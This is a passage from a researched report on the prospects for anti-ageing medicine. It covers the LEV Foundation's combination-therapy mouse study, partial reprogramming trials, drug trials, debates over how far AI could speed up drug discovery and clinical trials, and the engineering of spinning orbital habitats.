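In a statement from Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company he co-founded, Sinclair says that ageing comes largely from the loss of epigenetic information, "not irreversible damage". This information consists of chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. De Grey's list, by contrast, treats changes in these marks mainly as a cause of cancer. The LEV Foundation replies that restoring the marks would not break the links that stiffen tissue, or clear certain kinds of waste that even young cells cannot digest. Both sides could be partly right,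 in which case a successful treatment would have to restore the marks and also repair this damage.

The repairs may also interfere with each other. De Grey's cancer proposal would stop cells from rebuilding their telomeres. This would also prevent healthy stem cells from renewing themselves indefinitely, so doctors would have to keep supplying new ones. Yet one of the treatments the LEV Foundation has tested in mice instead adds telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (Kim and Burch, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of human cancers make extra telomerase. The foundation accepts that combined treatments may conflict and gives this as a reason to test them together in large animal studies.

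### One thousand middle-aged mice

The foundation's first such study ran from early 2023 until the last mouse died in February 2025. Its goal was "robust mouse rejuvenation", de Grey's name for a result striking enough to convince the public that medicine can defeat ageing. In 2004 he defined this as tripling the remaining lifespan of long-lived mice that had reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan. For mice that usually live 30 months, that would mean about 20 extra months.

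The present target is lower. Treatment must start when the mice are about 18 months old, in a strain that lives at least 30 months on average, and must add at least 12 months to both average and maximum lifespan. This would roughly double the time the mice have left.

The researchers used 1,000 mice, with ten groups of about 50 for each sex. Treatment began at about 19 months, which the foundation compares to age 60 in people. It combined one drug that slows ageing with three attempts at repair:

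- Rapamycin, mixed into the food, blocks a group of proteins that cells use to sense nutrients.
- A modified form of the drug navitoclax was supposed to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release inflammatory substances. Drugs of this kind are called senolytics.
- A virus, given through the nose, carried the gene for telomerase into the body.
- A transplant supplied blood-forming stem cells from young donor mice.

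Some mice received one of the four treatments, some received three, and some received all four. The researchers put some control mice through sham procedures and left others alone, to separate the effects of the treatments from the stress of receiving them.

Mice on all four treatments lived longer on average than both kinds of control. More of them survived into old age, but the oldest did not live radically longer, so deaths bunched together late in life. LEV Foundation calls this a "qualified win". It published the survival curves, but its written summary does not give the gain in months. Its *Progress at LEVF* (2025) acknowledges that the four treatments were not enough to reach the target.

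Males and females responded differently. Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as the full combination. Females that received everything except rapamycin survived about as well as the best groups for about a year, then died so quickly that their survival fell to the controls' level. Among males, the full combination did better than rapamycin alone over most of the survival curve. Some treatments that looked weak or even harmful alone seemed to help males when combined with rapamycin.

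The foundation concludes from the results in female mice that repair works but one round is not enough, because damage builds up again. This explanation is incomplete. If a treatment reversed three months of ageing and damage then returned at its usual speed, the treated mice should have kept dying about three months later than the controls. They would lose this entire advantage only if damage returned unusually fast or if something the treatments had not repaired killed them. The second possibility fits de Grey's theory, but it is not evidence that repeating the same treatments would work.

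Delivery problems also weakened the test. The injected form of the senolytic caused inflammation of the abdominal lining in pilot tests, so the researchers gave it by mouth. Given alone, it did not significantly extend lifespan. The mice did not suffer the drop in platelets that navitoclax normally causes, which suggests that their digestive systems had disabled most of the drug. The "four-treatment" mice may therefore have received only three working treatments. The stem cell transplants were stressful for the mice and hard to perform on a large scale.

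The foundation advocates repair and raises money for it, so its favourable reading of mixed results calls for some caution. But it posted raw survival data online during the study, which makes its claims easier to check. The most useful evidence may still come from its frozen tissue samples. For $50,000 to $100,000, it could begin testing them to see whether the treatments removed senescent cells or lengthened telomeres. A full analysis would cost about $300,000.

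### What the next mouse study would test

The follow-up would use 2,000 mice and cost about $5 million. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation Study 2* describes eight interventions in 20 combinations, with repeated doses for some of the repairs. Every treated mouse would also get rapamycin, so the study would measure what the other treatments add to the best drug already available. The foundation first hoped to start in the second half of 2025. In December 2025 it was running a pilot and expected to begin the main phase around mid-2026 and have significant results in 2028.

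Four of the eight interventions are stem cells, fresh blood albumin, partial reprogramming and a new way to kill senescent cells. The other four are less clearly forms of repair. One replaces dietary fats with versions that resist oxidation, which prevents new damage. The remaining three are the hormone oxytocin and two drugs that block signals linked to inflammation and stem cell decline.

None of the eight treatments breaks the links that stiffen tissue, moves mitochondrial genes into the nucleus or digests waste inside cells, so neither a great success nor a failure would show whether de Grey's list is complete. The study is a better test of the more modest idea that the benefits of several promising treatments can add up.

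### Resetting old cells

Partial reprogramming, the treatment behind Sinclair's theory, comes from work for which Shinya Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine. Yamanaka used four genes to turn adult cells back into something like embryonic cells, which can become any tissue. The genes make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off.

Fully reprogramming cells inside a living body would be dangerous. A nerve cell that lost its identity would stop working as a nerve cell, and fully reprogrammed cells can grow into tumours. Partial reprogramming switches the genes on only temporarily, in the hope that cells recover youthful patterns of gene activity and keep their identity. Life Biosciences uses three of Yamanaka's factors, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4. It leaves out the fourth, c-Myc, which has the strongest link to cancer, according to 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功*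 (2026).

In 2020, Sinclair's laboratory and its collaborators reported that the three factors helped damaged optic nerves regrow in mice. The factors also improved vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, which destroys the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. The company later reported better vision in monkeys with a similar nerve injury (Hutton, 2024, *Life Biosciences reports advances in nonhuman primate studies on partial epigenetic reprogramming*).

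The first human trial began in April 2026, when a doctor in Glendale, California, injected the company's treatment, ER-100, into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes the injection and this first phase of testing, which may last up to five years and is meant only to show that ER-100 does no harm. The plan includes up to 12 people with glaucoma and six people with another disease of the optic nerve.

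A harmless virus carries the three genes into the eye. The genes switch on when the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, and off when the patient stops. This gives doctors some control if the treatment starts to cause harm. In Scientific American's *World-first*, the longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein says that the risk of catastrophic side effects is high at this early stage, but that the eye is a good place to start because problems there are less likely to threaten life.

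Results for the first three patients came out in October at the annual meeting of the American Academy of Ophthalmology. All three had received the lowest dose in one eye and taken doxycycline for eight weeks. *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой* (Лищук, 2026) reports that none had a serious adverse event. In two, sensitivity to light rose by more than four decibels at 28 per cent or more of the points tested across their field of vision. A four-decibel gain means a person can detect a light about 2.5 times dimmer than before.

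The visual field improvements in two glaucoma patients are encouraging but weak evidence that the treatment improves sight. DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) notes that the trial has no control group and that everyone involved knows who received the treatment. Patients can also do better on a repeated vision test through practice or closer attention. The company did not disclose where the improved points were, how much the whole visual field changed or whether patients could read smaller letters on an eye chart. It is not yet known whether the gains last after patients stop taking doxycycline. The safety board has recommended tripling the dose for the next group, which should make any real effect easier to see.

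Even a lasting improvement would not show that the cells had become younger in general. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne, considers that a separate and bigger question. Life Biosciences says it is treating one disease at a time and not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body. Doing so would require getting the genes into a large share of the body's cells and stopping the process at the right point in each tissue. A mistake in a tiny fraction of those cells could cause cancer.

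### Drug trials in people

Rapamycin has the strongest evidence from animal studies of any drug tested against ageing. In 2009, three laboratories reported that it raised both median and maximum lifespan in male and female mice that began taking it at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. Kim and Burch report that later experiments, with various doses and starting ages, have lengthened median lifespan by 9 to 26 per cent.

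Trials in people have used much less direct measures, such as infections or pain. The table gives the main results. The last row covers metformin, a cheap diabetes drug.

| Drug | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin | 218 people aged 65 or over, 2014 | About 20 per cent stronger antibody response to flu vaccine |
| RTB101, which blocks the same proteins | PROTECTOR-1, people aged 65 or over | No reduction in respiratory illness |
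| Rapamycin, once a week | PEARL, 48 weeks | No significant reduction in abdominal fat |
| UBX0101, a senolytic | People with painful knee arthritis, 2020 | No better than placebo |
| UBX1325, a senolytic | ASPIRE, people with diabetic eye disease, 2025 | Did not show that it was as good as the standard drug |
| Metformin | TAME, 3,000 people over six years | Stalled for lack of money |

PEARL found more lean tissue and less pain among women on the highest dose, but the researchers treated these findings as ideas to test in future trials. The same caution applies to drugs related to rapamycin. An earlier, smaller trial of a drug combination reported fewer respiratory infections in older people, but PROTECTOR-1 did not find this benefit.

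Senolytics had also looked promising in mice, where removing senescent cells delayed several diseases of old age. UNITY Biotechnology, the company behind both senolytics in the table, was worth $700 million in 2018, but its shareholders voted to dissolve it in September 2025. Its drugs may have failed because senescent cells matter less in the diseases tested than researchers thought, or because the drugs did not kill enough of these cells.

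In 2003, Sinclair's laboratory reported that resveratrol, a plant compound, activated an enzyme linked to ageing and made yeast live longer. The drug company GSK paid $720 million in 2008 for Sirtris, a company he had co-founded to develop such drugs. Scientists at Amgen and Pfizer then found that the enzyme's apparent activation depended on a fluorescent tag used in the laboratory test. GSK also stopped a resveratrol trial in cancer patients after some suffered kidney damage. This failure is a good reason to wait for controlled trials of ER-100, though it doesn't make ER-100 less likely to work.

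None of the trials in the table measured lifespan, so none could show whether a drug makes people live longer. A trial that did would need thousands of people and many years. The US Food and Drug Administration does not recognise ageing as a condition that a drug can treat, so companies usually test their drugs against a single disease. TAME would get closer by measuring how long metformin delays heart disease, cancer, dementia and death, taken together. The agency accepted the trial's design in 2015, but companies have had little reason to pay for it.

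A similar trial of aspirin, ASPREE, shows that such studies are feasible. It followed 19,000 older people for a median of 4.7 years and measured how long they lived without dementia or lasting disability. Aspirin did not lengthen that time.

Trials in dogs could give results sooner than trials in people, because few dogs live much beyond 15 years. The Dog Aging Project's TRIAD trial compares rapamycin with a placebo in pet dogs, and the company Loyal is testing the drug LOY-002 in older dogs. Both trials measure lifespan directly and were still running in 2025.

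### How much larger the effects would have to be

Rapamycin has extended the lifespan of mice by up to 26 per cent, which would be about seven months for a mouse with a typical lifespan of 27 months. The same percentage increase would give 21 more years to a person who would otherwise live to 82. If de Grey is right about drugs that imitate hunger, people would gain closer to seven months. At the pace of the 2010s, life expectancy for men in Western Europe rises by seven months in just over three years.

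Even the 21-year gain would be far from escape velocity, because it would happen only once. Escape velocity requires death rates to keep falling by about 9 per cent a year, so another treatment of the same size would have to arrive within about 21 years and add its full effect to the first. The mouse target of 12 extra months is proportionally larger, at 40 per cent of a 30-month life, but more treatments would have to follow it too.

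Researchers have little evidence that gains can add up in this way. In the foundation's female mice, adding three treatments to rapamycin gave almost no benefit over rapamycin alone. The males did better, but the oldest of them did not live radically longer either.

A treatment that helps more individuals reach old age without extending maximum lifespan would raise the threshold for longevity escape velocity, because death rates would climb more steeply in the final years. If the risk of death rose by 12 per cent with each year of age instead of 10, death rates would have to fall by 10.7 per cent a year to cancel ageing, instead of 9.1.

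## How much AI could speed up medicine against ageing

New treatments for ageing are arriving far too slowly for longevity escape velocity. Some leaders of AI companies expect AI to make biological research at least five to ten times as fast. Their argument is much stronger for discovering treatments than for proving that they lengthen life, because a trial can't finish until human bodies have had time to respond.

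### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former researcher in biology and neuroscience, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That period starts only when AI is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Today's systems meet part of this definition, since they can prove theorems that had long been open, but METR found them weak at judging which research is worth doing.

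Amodei argues that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because they seem to depend more on skill than on money or long experiments. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

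Amodei expects AI to speed up nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, directing laboratory robots and inventing new ways to measure things. But AI could not make cells divide or mice age faster, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He therefore doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are compatible because he expects a fixed delay for each round of experiments but almost no limit on how many experiments could run at the same time.

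Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures, similarly told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. But Olshansky estimates that curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy only to about 90, unless the cures also slowed or reversed ageing.

### Doubling the human lifespan

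Amodei also expects the compressed century to double the human lifespan to 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he calls another doubling "on trend". He accepts that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that the next doubling would require slowing ageing. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. At Davos in January 2025, he said AI might achieve the doubling in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

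Recent trends don't support Amodei's doubling of the human lifespan, which would require about 75 more years. At Western Europe's pace in the 2010s, a century of progress would add about 18 years to men's life expectancy and 11 to women's. Even the older record pace of three months a year would add only 25 years.

The same figures are more favourable to escape velocity, which requires life expectancy to rise by one year per year. If a century of progress at the 2010s pace happened in ten years, life expectancy would rise by 1.8 years per year for men and 1.1 for women. If only 50 years' worth happened in that time, the gains would be 0.9 and 0.5, which is not enough. Amodei's forecast therefore includes rates above and below the threshold. Even the highest rate would have to continue after the first decade to maintain escape velocity.

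Amodei thinks escape velocity could come after the human lifespan doubles. He suggests that once people can live to 150, most of those alive today may have enough time to wait for further treatments, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

### From hypothesis to approved drug

A new drug usually starts with a hypothesis, for example that blocking a certain protein will slow a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks the protein and test it in cells and animals. Researchers then run trials to check its safety in a few people (Phase 1), look for signs that it works (Phase 2), and test it in a larger group (Phase 3). Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

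OpenAI puts the whole path at 12 to 15 years in a report on AI and the life sciences. The first duration in the table is roughly that total minus the other two durations.

| Stage | Typical time | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory tests | 3 to 6 years | Choosing the protein, designing the molecule, predicting side effects | Experiments on cells and animals |
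| Human trials | 8.3 years | Choosing doses, finding patients, paperwork | Waiting for benefits and harms to appear |
| FDA review | 10 months | Preparing and checking documents | Deciding whether the evidence is good enough |

In 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model meant to help researchers design drugs ten times as fast. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) points out that trials and approval would then set the pace. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with five for discovery and seven for trials and approval. Making discovery ten times as fast saves only 4.5 years:

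| Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | none |
| 6 months | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 times |
| Instant | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 4 years | 3 times |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 times |

Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for lung disease, has followed this pattern so far. Alex Zhavoronkov, founder of its developer Insilico Medicine, told Drug Discovery & Development that the company chose the molecule in February 2021, 18 months after the project began, and announced the first human trial nine months later. The drug was in Phase 3 in September 2026, nearly five years after that announcement.

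The last row of the table uses Amodei's own guess, from a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that trials might take about one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei was confusing the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. OpenAI reports that 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. If AI raised that to 50 per cent, the same number of trials would produce about six times as many medicines, but each would take just as long to test.

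More medicines could still matter a great deal. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and companies tested them all in parallel, then after a wait of about seven years, ten times as many would reach patients each year. Under the Gompertz figures used earlier, about nine in ten 60-year-olds would survive that wait, but only half of 80-year-olds would.

The delay slows progress more if researchers must learn from one treatment before they can design the next. In a decade, they could complete one round at 7.5 years per round, two at four years and six at 1.5 years.

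### Why trials of longer life are slow

In 2007, de Grey suggested to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that there be a prize for extending life. One obstacle was that the only obvious way to compare treatments was to wait for the participants to die, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case of this problem, since proving that a treatment works could take decades.

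Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Trials of drugs with strong effects need far fewer patients, and he cites the mRNA COVID vaccines, which he says were approved in nine months.

A rough calculation supports both of them. Take a trial of 3,000 people, half of them on a placebo, with the death rates used earlier (1 per cent a year at 60, rising by 10 per cent with each year of age). Suppose the treatment works immediately and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting its effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. The trial would have to last about this long:

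| Effect on death rates | Participants aged 70 | Participants aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut by half | 1 year | 6 years |
| Cut by a fifth | 7 years | 21 years |

Trials in old people could therefore quickly show the benefit of a treatment powerful enough to matter for escape velocity, if it repaired damage and immediately reduced their risk of death. A drug that only slows further ageing would take much longer to show a benefit. If it slowed ageing by a fifth, death rates would be only about 17 per cent lower after ten years of treatment.

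COVID vaccines are a poor guide to how quickly a drug that slows ageing could be tested. During a pandemic, enough people in the placebo group catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine works, but the effects of slower ageing build up over decades.

Even the one-year trial would show only that fewer 70-year-olds were dying, not how long the survivors would live. Amodei concedes in a footnote that researchers might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without knowing it. Someone aged 110 today would not turn 150 for another 40 years.

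### Ageing clocks as a substitute for waiting

The proposed shortcut is to measure biological age with ageing clocks instead of waiting for deaths. In *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies*, Xiao, Lau and colleagues (2026) review clocks that use proteins. Developers train some of these clocks to predict people's actual age and others to predict their risk of death. If a change in a clock after 12 weeks could replace the result of a seven-year trial, researchers could test about 30 treatments one after another in seven years. Amodei guesses that a reliable clock may be the most important thing ageing research lacks.

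Ageing clocks do contain information about health. Fight Aging!'s *Age Acceleration in Various Proteomic Clocks Correlates with Risk of Mortality* describes a 2026 study in which people who seemed older than their age on several protein clocks had higher risks of death, dementia and several cancers. The clocks predicted death about as well as classical lifestyle risk factors.

But predicting death is not enough to make a clock a good substitute. Grey hair also predicts a higher risk of death, because older people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. Researchers need to know that when a treatment lowers a clock's estimate of age, people live longer or stay healthy longer. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* notes that any clock might overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can tell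 in advance which.

Checking whether an ageing clock can replace long trials requires trials that measure both the clock and the outcome. Researchers would still have to run at least some long trials, and some of the treatments would have to work. After that, every company could use the clock.

Teslo gives a discouraging precedent from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a substitute for counting fractures. The science held them up less than other obstacles did. Companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the approval process was long and opaque. AI could analyse such data quickly, but only if companies shared it. Funding is less of a problem for ageing research than it was. *From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026) reports that in March 2026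 the US research agency ARPA-H allocated $144 million to biological markers of ageing and tests of drugs to slow it.

### Rentosertib and the six clocks

In September 2026, *Nature Biotechnology* published an early test of this approach by Insilico and its academic partners. They studied the drug rentosertib in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK. Insilico's AI picked out TNIK because it seemed to be involved in both scarring and six of the recognised hallmarks of ageing, according to *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026).

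The study reused data from a Phase 2a trial. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that 42 of the 71 patients gave blood at the start and after two, four and twelve weeks. Three groups took different doses of the drug and a fourth took a placebo, with about ten people in each. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins and put the results into six clocks built by different teams. Vincent (2026), in *Insilico’s co-CEO hopes ‘we might have a chance to stop biological aging’*, reports that predicted biological age fell by about three years on average among patients on the drug, and by up to six years on one measure.

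Chance probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers made 54 comparisons, one for each combination of six clocks, three doses and three follow-up dates, and 21 were statistically significant. When they randomly reshuffled the data, an average of only 0.15 were significant.

Separating ageing from disease is the harder problem. One reviewer of *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026) called this the study's central problem, in comments the journal published with the paper. Many proteins that change with age also differ between sick and healthy people of the same age. A drug that relieved a severe lung disease would make patients look younger on the clocks even if it had no effect on ageing.

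The researchers replied that changes in biological age were only weakly related to changes in lung capacity. The reviewer was not convinced, because a patient's inflammation or metabolism could improve while lung capacity stayed the same.

Two other results fit poorly with the idea that the drug slows ageing. The effect was largest at week four and had partly faded by week twelve, although treatment continued. The clocks responded most consistently to 30 mg twice a day, while lung capacity improved most on 60 mg once a day. This difference could mean that the drug acts on ageing and scarring in different ways, or it could be noise in very small groups. The analysis also left out patients who had stopped treatment because of severe side effects, which may have made the drug look better.

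After the reviews, the researchers toned down their claims and presented the study as a blueprint for measuring ageing within ordinary disease trials, which may be its most useful contribution. Companies already pay for trials of drugs for age-related diseases, so adding blood tests for ageing is much cheaper than starting a separate trial. The obvious next step is to test rentosertib in people who don't have lung disease, because healthier lungs could not then explain a younger reading on the ageing clocks.

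Feng Ren, one of Insilico's two chief executives, told an audience in Macau that "we might have a chance to stop biological aging". But the other, Zhavoronkov, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI has brought a doubling of lifespans within reach is "absolute nonsense". *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes That Its AI-Discovered Fibrosis Drug Can Reverse* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026) reports Zhavoronkov's estimate that it would take a decade to prove that rentosertib acts against ageing, if regulators approve it at all. In the most optimistic case, he thinks doctors might be able to turn back a person's biological clock in the next decade or so.

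Zhavoronkov also said that no drug has ever been clinically proven to extend life, which is true only of drugs against ageing. His scepticism carries some weight because it goes against his company's commercial interest. (He is not always so restrained, and has also talked about what would follow if the drug added three years to everyone's life.)

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Rentosertib is unusual in having reached Phase 3. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reported in April that only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached human trials, and that they had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. As of May, the FDA had not yet approved any, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026).

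Phase 2 trials usually show whether researchers' theory of the disease was right. The ordinary failure rate of AI-designed drugs at this stage suggests that AI has so far been better at finding molecules than at choosing what they should do. The evidence is weak, though, because there are few such drugs and companies designed them years ago with much less capable AI. Drugs designed with the AI of 2026 have not had time to produce Phase 2 results.

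### Simulated patients and missing data

Amodei's best answer to slow trials is that AI might make some of them unnecessary. Better animal models, cell cultures or computer simulations could predict which drugs will work in people, so fewer drugs would fail and researchers would need fewer trials. He considers this especially important for ageing, which takes decades to observe.

Teslo objects that AI would need human data to learn to make such predictions. Developers train today's systems mostly on data from cells in dishes and from animals, and most results in animals don't carry over to people. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* likewise argues that biology lacks the high-quality data that even a superintelligence would need. Better AI therefore depends on better trial data, which comes only from running trials. The wait for trial results resembles the minimum generation time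 in Ord's model of AI research, except that trials take years.

Osteoporosis is Teslo's strongest case, because researchers already have something close to the accurate model Amodei hopes for. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict a drug's effects so well that 84 per cent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two new osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare, so a Phase 3 trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion, which can be too expensive even when the drug is very likely to work.

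This also weakens the case for running many trials in parallel. AI can multiply the number of researchers, but every trial still needs its own patients and money. Investors prefer diseases whose trials give quick results. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts early substitute measures in blood cancer trials, but does so only about half the time for solid tumours. Without an accepted ageing clock, AI could speed up cancer medicine enormously without doing the same for medicine against ageing.

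But the osteoporosis example only partly rebuts Amodei's argument. Those trials are large because fractures are rare and new drugs must improve on existing ones. A trial of a treatment that halved death rates in 70-year-olds would need only about 65 deaths to show the effect. Who is right therefore depends on whether AI finds a treatment that strong or a series of modest ones, which the evidence so far doesn't settle.

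### Rules that could shorten trials

Governments could speed up trials without any advance in biology. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that companies there can begin dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the plans first.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that AI would overload the system unless agencies changed it. He wants them to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations of side effects, simulated comparison groups or substitute measures of ageing. The Petrie-Flom Center article points out that laboratory analysis can sometimes replace a patient trial when a drug is a near copy of an approved one, but that only a trial can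 show whether a drug works when it acts on a target nobody has tested in people. Most treatments for ageing act on such untested targets.

The FDA has moved cautiously in this direction. Delaney (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that in spring 2026 the agency asked for advice on using AI in early human trials and on making it easier to find new uses for existing drugs. The second request could help rapamycin and metformin, which doctors already prescribe for other purposes. But the agency's position on ageing has not changed, so even if a drug reversed every measure of biological age, its developer would need to show that it helps with a condition other than ageing.

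## What an orbital habitat needs in order to keep people alive

Some of the evidence needed for orbital habitats, as for anti-ageing medicine, can come only from observing people for decades. Nobody has been born or grown up in space. Most of the other problems are engineering problems. A habitat has to hold air, spin fast enough to give its residents weight, block radiation, grow food and get rid of heat. Simple physics is enough to estimate roughly how much material each of these takes. In most designs, radiation shielding weighs far more than everything else combined.

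### The main designs

Much of the detailed work goes back to NASA's 1975 summer study, in which 19 professors, six students and three volunteers designed a colony for 10,000 people. *Space Settlements* (Johnson and Holbrow, 1977) presents the design and gives dimensions and masses for every shape the study compared. The National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement, keeps the chapters online.

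The study group chose a torus, a ring-shaped tube 130 metres thick and almost 1.8 kilometres across, now known as the Stanford torus. A sphere or cylinder of the same radius needs about four times as much structural material per square metre of living space. Clusters of small dumbbells would have been lighter still, but the group thought that short views and closely spaced cables would make them oppressive to live in.

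A Bernal sphere turning once a minute would have held 75,000 people, far more than the study wanted. At 1.9 turns a minute and slightly less than Earth gravity, its radius shrinks to 236 metres, which suits 10,000 people with farms in separate rings outside. O'Neill's Island One was a sphere of about this size. His largest design, Island Three, was the pair of cylinders, each 6.4 kilometres wide and up to 32 kilometres long. Cooper and Popeski (2022), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, say that his biggest habitats would have housed several million people.

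Globus, Covey and Faber (2017), in *Space Settlement*, looked for the smallest habitat in which families could live. They started from Kalpana One, an earlier cylindrical design, and shrank it to 112 metres across and 56 metres long. It would orbit close to Earth, directly above the equator.

| Design | Radius | Residents | Mass without shielding | Shielding | Tonnes per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
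| Stanford torus | 895 m | 10,000 | 194,000 t | 9.9 million t | 1,010 |
| Bernal sphere | 236 m | 10,000 | 100,000 t | 3.3 million t | 340 |
| Kalpana One, modified | 224 m | 7,850 | 209,000 t | 3.9 million t | 519 |
| Small low-orbit cylinder | 56 m | 490 | 8,500 t | none | 17 |

The figures in the first two rows are somewhat too low because they leave out buildings and soil. The last row is also optimistic, because it gives each resident 40 square metres of floor at full gravity and reserves none for farming. NASA's study allowed 67 square metres, including farms. By that standard, the small cylinder would house about 290 people, at 29 tonnes per person, unless the farms went on inner decks.

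### Spinning to replace gravity

People standing on the inside of a spinning hull move in a circle, so the floor has to keep pushing them towards the centre. They feel this push as weight. Its strength is

a = ω²R

where R is the distance from the axis and ω is the rate of turning in radians per second. One turn a minute is 2π/60, or about 0.105 radians per second. Setting a to Earth's 9.8 metres per second squared gives a radius of about 895 metres. Doubling the spin rate divides the radius by four.

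| Turns a minute | Radius for Earth gravity | Speed of the floor | Weight gained by walking with the spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 895 m | 94 m/s | 3.2 per cent |
| 2 | 224 m | 47 m/s | 6.5 per cent |
| 4 | 56 m | 23 m/s | 13.2 per cent |

The last column assumes a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second. People walking the other way would become lighter by a similar amount. Spin also deflects anything that moves towards or away from the axis. NSS's *Human Needs in Space*, another chapter of the NASA study, calculates that someone who jumped about half a metre in the torus would land 5 centimetres to one side. At four turns a minute, the distance would be about 20 centimetres.

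Habitats could be smaller if people needed less gravity, but nobody knows how much they need. Astronauts in the early space programme lost 1 to 2 per cent of their bone calcium a month, and the loss had not slowed by the end of the longest Skylab mission. The 1975 group had no data on long stays at any level between weightlessness and Earth gravity, so it required at least 90 per cent of Earth's. The evidence had barely improved when *Space Settlement Population Rotation Tolerance* (Globus and Hall, 2017) reviewed it four decades later. The only people who had lived in partial gravity were the twelve astronauts who walked on the Moon, none of them for long.

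Artificial gravity seems to work. On a Soviet satellite in 1977, rats in a centrifuge kept their bone strength and lived longer than rats without one. Four astronauts who used a centrifuge on a 1998 space shuttle flight had normal blood pressure responses after landing, while one of the two who did not use it had trouble.

### How much spin people tolerate

The NASA group limited its torus to one rotation a minute because spinning makes people sick, especially when they turn their heads. The group expected many residents to commute between the spinning ring and weightless workshops, which might stop them from adapting. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 study from MIT, called the data "scant and contradictory" and allowed three rotations a minute for a hand-picked crew, a limit it described as arbitrary.

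The best-known experiments on how people tolerate rotation took place in a windowless rotating room, 4.6 metres across, at a US Navy laboratory in Florida. In 1960, Ashton Graybiel's team kept six people in it for two days at each of five speeds. At 3.8 turns a minute, symptoms were mild and people adapted within a day. At 5.4, they found it highly stressful, though most adapted in about a day. At 10, they could not finish their tasks. One deaf man whose inner ear no longer sensed gravity never felt sick.

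A later experiment spun ten people, increasing the speed by one turn a minute at each step, and had them repeat set head movements at each speed. Seven became motion sick, four of them badly enough to stop, but some had little trouble even at ten turns a minute. In the test closest to a real habitat, four people lived for a week in a cabin on a 22-metre arm that turned four times a minute. Two did worse than usual on coordination tests for the first two days, but all four otherwise did well.

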